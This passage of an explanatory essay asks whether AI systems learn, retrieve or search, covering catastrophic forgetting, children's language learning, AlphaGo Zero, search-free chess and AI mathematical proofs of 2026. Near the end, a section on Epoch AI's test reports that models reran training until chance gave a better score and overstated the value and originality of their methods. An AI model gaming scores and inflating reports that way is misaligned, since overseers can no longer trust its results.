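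Models sometimes learn better from a prompt than from changes to their parameters. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on a set of facts often failed questions that reversed those facts, but could answer them when the facts were in the prompt. For example, a model trained on "Anna is Ben's mother" may fail to answer "Who is Anna's son?"

### What new training destroys

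Training a model on new data can damage what it learned before, because both depend on the same parameters. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model estimates café bills by adding one parameter for coffee and one for cake. It has trained only on bills for one of each, which total €10, and both parameters are now 5. It then trains on a bill for a single coffee at €3. Gradient descent lowers the coffee parameter to 3 but doesn't change the cake parameter, which didn't contribute to the error. The model now estimates €8 for a coffee and a cake, which it previously estimated correctly at €10.

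Parameters of 3 and 7 would fit both bills, and training on a mixture of old and new bills would find them. This is one reason developers update models in large, varied batches. Javed says that with a single stream of experience, the naive method "just completely destroys your prior knowledge".

Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". His first proposal is to give every parameter its own step size, learned during training, so that most parameters barely change when a new example arrives. His second is to continually add new units with random weights and keep those that prove useful. This addresses a different problem, which is that networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. In 2023, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden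 layers. Adding new units largely prevented the decline.

Nobody has yet shown that combining the two ideas works for a large language model. Sutton hopes to combine them within a couple of years. Javed says developers would have to train such a model from scratch, because it must learn how to learn as well as what to know. As of 2026, companies can update released models, but a model that safely learns from each conversation as it happens remains a research goal.

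### Words heard and words read

Children learn continually, and from much less language than these models do. The psychologist Michael Frank told Stanford Engineering that a 16-month-old has probably heard 15 million words, while GPT-3 trained on 500 billion, over 30,000 times as many. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) puts a child's total by about age 12 at roughly 100 million words. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are about 11 trillion words, 110,000 times the child's total. In Wilkins's *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (2026), Frank says that training GPT-2 on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator", while a toddler who has heard that many can speak in sentences.

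Researchers have tried to close the gap. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the BabyLM Challenge, which since 2023 has invited teams to train models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded around individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more of this data, the models improved acceptably at grammar but less at word meanings and world knowledge. Results varied considerably from one child's data to another's. Words that were easy for children also tended to be easy for the models.

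Text alone leaves out most of what a child experiences. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* describes a network trained on video frames from one child's head-mounted camera and about 250,000 words of speech. It learned to connect some words with what they refer to, although its designers had built in nothing about language. In a Russian news report from November 2026, Kuznetsova-Fantoni wrote that the vocabulary of a network trained on a thousand days of infants' audio grew at a pace similar to real children's. Antipov's Russian article *AI Lived Two Years as a Child and Didn't Learn a Word* (2026) reports that a network began to acquire words only once it could return to past experience, which the headline compares to sleep.

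Learning still counts as learning when it takes more data. Mitchell's definition sets no minimum speed, and a pupil who needs a hundred lessons has still learned. Needing a lot of data does fit the retrieval view, since a look-up table needs an entry for every case. But it also fits a learner that starts with few useful preferences, like the program that had to consider all 256 surcharge rules.

Children probably start with many such preferences. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist quoted by MIT, says that humans "start out intelligent at simple things", while AI can start "very dumb". If evolution supplied part of what a child needs, the child has less to learn from the words it hears.

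Children also choose much of their own data. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Caroline Rowland describes how they create new chances to learn by handling objects, crawling towards new toys and pointing at whatever interests them. A model trained on an ordinary collection of text has no such control over its data, which may partly explain why it needs thousands of words for every word a child hears.

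## Whether AI discoveries come from learning, recombination or search

In 2026, AI systems produced results that nobody knew, including proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. People who think networks only fetch and blend stored patterns can explain such a result in three ways: the solution was already in print, the system combined known methods, or it tried so many candidates that one worked. If none of these explains the result, the system invented something.

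### Four routes to a result

An answer alone does not show how a system found it. Suppose someone asks a system for a whole number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. One answer is 1,729, which equals both 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³.

| Route | How it leads to such a number |
|---|---|
| Finding it in the literature | Read about 1,729 in a biography of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan |
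| Trying many candidates | Check the whole numbers one by one until one works |
| Combining known methods | Take Leonhard Euler's formula, which gives solutions in fractions, and multiply out the denominators |
| Inventing a construction | Devise a formula like Euler's when nobody has one |

Telling these routes apart requires knowing what had already been published, how many candidates the system could have tried and how its argument works. Most cases mix several routes, and search usually depends on some judgement about which candidates to try.

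A 2023 paper in *Nature* by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows such a mixture. They studied a version of the card game Set, in which three cards form a "set" if, for every property, they are all the same or all different. They wanted to find the largest collection of cards that contains no set. With eight properties, there are 6,561 cards and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections. The researchers wrote a program that goes through the cards in some order and keeps each one that does not complete a set. A language model wrote only the rule for the order, another program counted the cards kept, and the best rules went back into the prompt. After roughly a million attempts, one rule kept 512 cards, 16 more than the previous record. Trying a million random collections would have had no realistic chance of finding one that large, so the result depended on the researchers'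 program and on the model's ability to propose rules worth trying.

### Go with and without search

Games allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can switch off a program's search and measure how well the network plays alone. In "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely from games against itself. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program then uses the network to look ahead:

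1. Starting from the current position, follow a line of play. At each point, choose the move with the highest score, which is Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n). Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often it has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant.
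2. On reaching a position that the search has not visited before, have the network evaluate it.
3. Add this evaluation to the averages of all the moves that led there.
4. Repeat 1,600 times, then play the move that the search tried most often.

For example, the search might have made 100 tries from a position, with c set to 1. It has tried move A 80 times, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.50, which gives a score of 0.56. It has tried move B only 4 times, with P = 0.1 and Q = 0.40, which gives 0.60. The search therefore tries B next, although A looks better so far. The network's probabilities lead the search to spend most of its tries on promising moves, and the formula makes sure that it occasionally tries neglected ones.

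After each game, training by gradient descent moves the network's probabilities towards the share of tries that the search gave each move, and its estimates towards the actual result. The search usually finds better moves than the network picks without looking ahead, so training on the search's results improves the network. Each improvement in the network also improves the next search.

Silver and colleagues compared the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

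| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo in 2015, when it beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo in 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Taken literally, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. So the sceptics are right that AlphaGo Zero owes its superhuman strength partly to run-time search. But even without looking ahead, the network was nearly as strong as the 2015 program that beat a professional. Training started with random parameters and random play, and over the next 40 days and 29 million games it changed only the parameters, not the search procedure.

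### Chess without search

Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed run-time search in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" (2024). They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15 billion or so examples. During play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program makes the move with the highest estimate.

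In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. It had a little help from Stockfish, which could choose the move when the network rated its five best moves as at least 99% likely to win. This was because the network tended to play without making progress in positions it had already won.

Stockfish calculates its estimates by searching, so training transferred the results of many searches into the network's parameters. Kambhampati would call this compiling reasoning into retrieval. But chess games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded, and the network must judge these by their similarities to other positions. The rating doesn't show how far this judgement extends, and the network might fail on boards with randomly scattered pieces, as language models often did.

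### What self-play leaves for people to supply

AlphaGo Zero used no human games and generated its own training data, so the claim that a network only reproduces patterns supplied by its training data needs rewording. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human experts' games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it after less than 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard opening sequences that people play in the corners, then came to prefer variations that people had not used. It was surprisingly late to master the "ladder", a long chase across the board that beginners learn in their first lessons.

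People still supplied a great deal. They gave the program the rules, which let it simulate any line of play without error, and a way to score finished games. They also chose the search procedure and a network design suited to a grid, and built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. The reward provided very little information by comparison. Each game's win or loss provides at most one bit, so 29 million games provide at most 3.6 megabytes.

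People had known the rules of Go for more than two thousand years without finding AlphaGo Zero's new moves, although a critic can say that everything the program found was implicit in the rules. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero, a related program that plays chess, and selected those missing from human games. Four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these ideas and then did better on new positions, so AlphaZero had learned something that experts could learn from it.

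Self-play needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. Mathematics has one for proofs, since a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language.

### Solutions that were already in print

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved 10 unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post.

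This was plainly retrieval. It produced no new mathematics, but it was useful because a solution may be in an obscure paper that describes the problem in different terms. It also showed that people can mistake retrieval for discovery, which is a good reason to check the literature before crediting a model with a new result.

A case from January 2026 is harder to classify because ChatGPT both looked up earlier work and added to it. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* describes how Neel Somani pasted a problem into ChatGPT and received a full solution 15 minutes later. The model had found a 2013 post in which the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies solved a similar problem, but its own proof differed from Elkies's in important ways and was more complete.

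The First Proof test, held in the spring of 2026, used unpublished problems so that models could not rely on published solutions. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model solved six of the ten problems and that top mathematicians still did better. Results from the following autumn have made that comparison out of date.

### OpenAI's October release

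On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. It also reports that OpenAI included a complete proof checked by Lean for 42% of the problems.

Published solutions cannot explain a release of this kind, since it includes problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Trying very many candidates is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and it failed on roughly nine out of ten, so the successes are partly due to the number of problems it attempted. Counterexamples also suit trial and error, because a single object that breaks a rule is enough to disprove it. But only 21% of the results are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs.

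The amount of computing used limits how much trial and error was possible. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from one prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours amount to between 1 and 20 million tokens. If an attempt takes 1,000 tokens, 20 million tokens allow 20,000 attempts. Even if each step of an argument had only ten plausible options, 20,000 attempts would cover all the four-step arguments but only a fifth of the five-step ones, and one of the papers is 62 pages long. The model must therefore have been able to pick out promising steps, an ability it acquired from training.

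### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

Run-time search played a larger part in the best-known result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. In September, OpenAI proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that the effort took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent a century.

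Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, compares such systems to a research team. The systems draw on published mathematics, choose a strategy, break the problem into smaller claims and try to prove each one. Some agents supervise others and abandon unproductive approaches. Pagel says brute force cannot solve such problems. AlphaGo Zero is a fair comparison because its network also proposes moves to try, and its search tests far more of them than the network could evaluate in a single pass.

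The origin of the central idea is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI denies seeing that work. OpenAI also says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a strategy that people and another company's model had begun. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to prove the stronger result that a flow can break down without any outside force.

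Another proof from November establishes a result that trying cases could not. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places them on its centre line. Pagel notes that computers had confirmed this for the first 12 trillion zeros, but there are infinitely many. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved a generalised version of the hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages. Pagel expects the proof to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody has read it, so nobody can yet judge how original it is.

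### How original the proofs are

Experts have reached different verdicts on the results they have examined. In the October release, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Before that, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin sliver that narrows along its length. Leech and colleagues tentatively rate the proof's originality as "nothing much", a verdict they take from social media. The 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, although it also contains a new sieve, a technique for counting primes. OpenAI obtained this result outside its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume it took far more than three hours of computing.

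Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls the models "good at combining existing things" in Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem*, which concerns a conjecture that an AI model refuted. In the same article, Bloom suggests that AI is most useful for exploring a thousand dead ends to find the occasional connection that people had missed.

Calling a proof a combination does not explain how anyone found it. A field with 1,000 methods has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of these are useless, and the methods in the useful ones often need much new work before they fit together. The number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result about the zeros without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians had access to both methods of comparison but had not managed to combine them.

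Other proofs in the release depart further from earlier work. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for a range of optimisation problems, computers cannot efficiently find even slightly better approximations than a standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's version on the day of its release. Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, a way of writing out information at greater length so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz says the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built up recursively and unlike the two codes that specialists would have expected.

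Moshkovitz also complained that the paper names earlier works without explaining why their methods apply, and that many of its citations are irrelevant. These were first impressions, and Aaronson wrote that almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs yet. But few people are better placed than Moshkovitz to recognise a familiar code. A sceptic could still call the construction recombination because it uses recursion, an old technique, and because every construction has parts. By that standard, all of mathematics is recombination, and the word no longer distinguishes machines from people.

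Two further results support Moshkovitz's impression. Aaronson describes a new method for multiplying large tables of numbers as completely different from the approach behind earlier records. The second result concerns a problem about which equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had tried to approach it by defining the whole numbers within the fractions with a certain type of formula, but nobody had succeeded. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof avoids that step.

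The elliptic-curve records are at the other end of the range. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to construct all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Curves of high rank are extremely rare, and the record took 18 years to rise from 28 to 29. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that in September 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude with a relatively simple prompt to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. A month later, Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li reached 32. Andrej Dujella's record page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the 32 independent solutions, which anyone can check by putting them into the equation.

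These AI-assisted searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (November 2026). The general idea is to start from a family of curves that all have fairly high rank and test many of them to find one with an even higher rank. The sceptics' description fits this well, because the searches used a known method and tried many candidates.

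### An attempt to have models invent a training method

Epoch AI, a research group, tested invention more directly by asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, for a new way to train language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their work with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

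Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and at equal running times it achieved 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and in their write-ups they overstated how useful and original their methods were.

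The test is good evidence that these models could not match a recent human invention in machine learning. It is weaker evidence that they cannot invent at all, because GPT-5.6 Sol also proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The two tasks differ partly in their feedback. A proof checker rejects a false step at once, while a training run is expensive and its score varies by chance, so a useless idea can look like a good one.

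Making the idea work was also difficult. SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models, but neither fully matched its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning it, and Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but stopped after several disappointing experiments. A model that cannot make a remembered idea work might also fail to develop a good idea of its own.

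### Whether human discovery would pass the same test

People rarely discover anything without relying on earlier methods. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2003, built on Richard Hamilton's Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing out shapes. Perelman later turned down the million-dollar prize and said Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. The people who set the elliptic-curve record in 2024 also used Elkies's approach. If using that approach means Claude's curves are not discoveries, then the 2024 curve is not a discovery either.

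In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had done the preliminaries. He describes those as a "giant conceptual find-and-replace" on a dozen or so classical papers. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem ought to be true and finding the concepts needed to state it. On this view, a proof may be mostly recombination, whether a person or an AI produces it, and the originality lies in the definitions.

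Models have shown much less of this second ability. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi writes that he has seen little evidence of "sustained theory-building" from the models he uses for research. But he was describing his own use, just before OpenAI's release. The release was not designed to test this ability either, and consisted of answers to questions that people had already formulated. The code in the Unique Games proof may be a new concept of the kind Bessis values, but mathematicians will have to understand it before it can prove useful elsewhere.

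A standard that requires new concepts would also exclude most human research, since most papers prove theorems in terms someone else defined. Bessis applies this standard to his own work. He made his reputation by solving a classical problem in his field, but he thinks more highly of the definitions he had worked out earlier, which made the solution possible.
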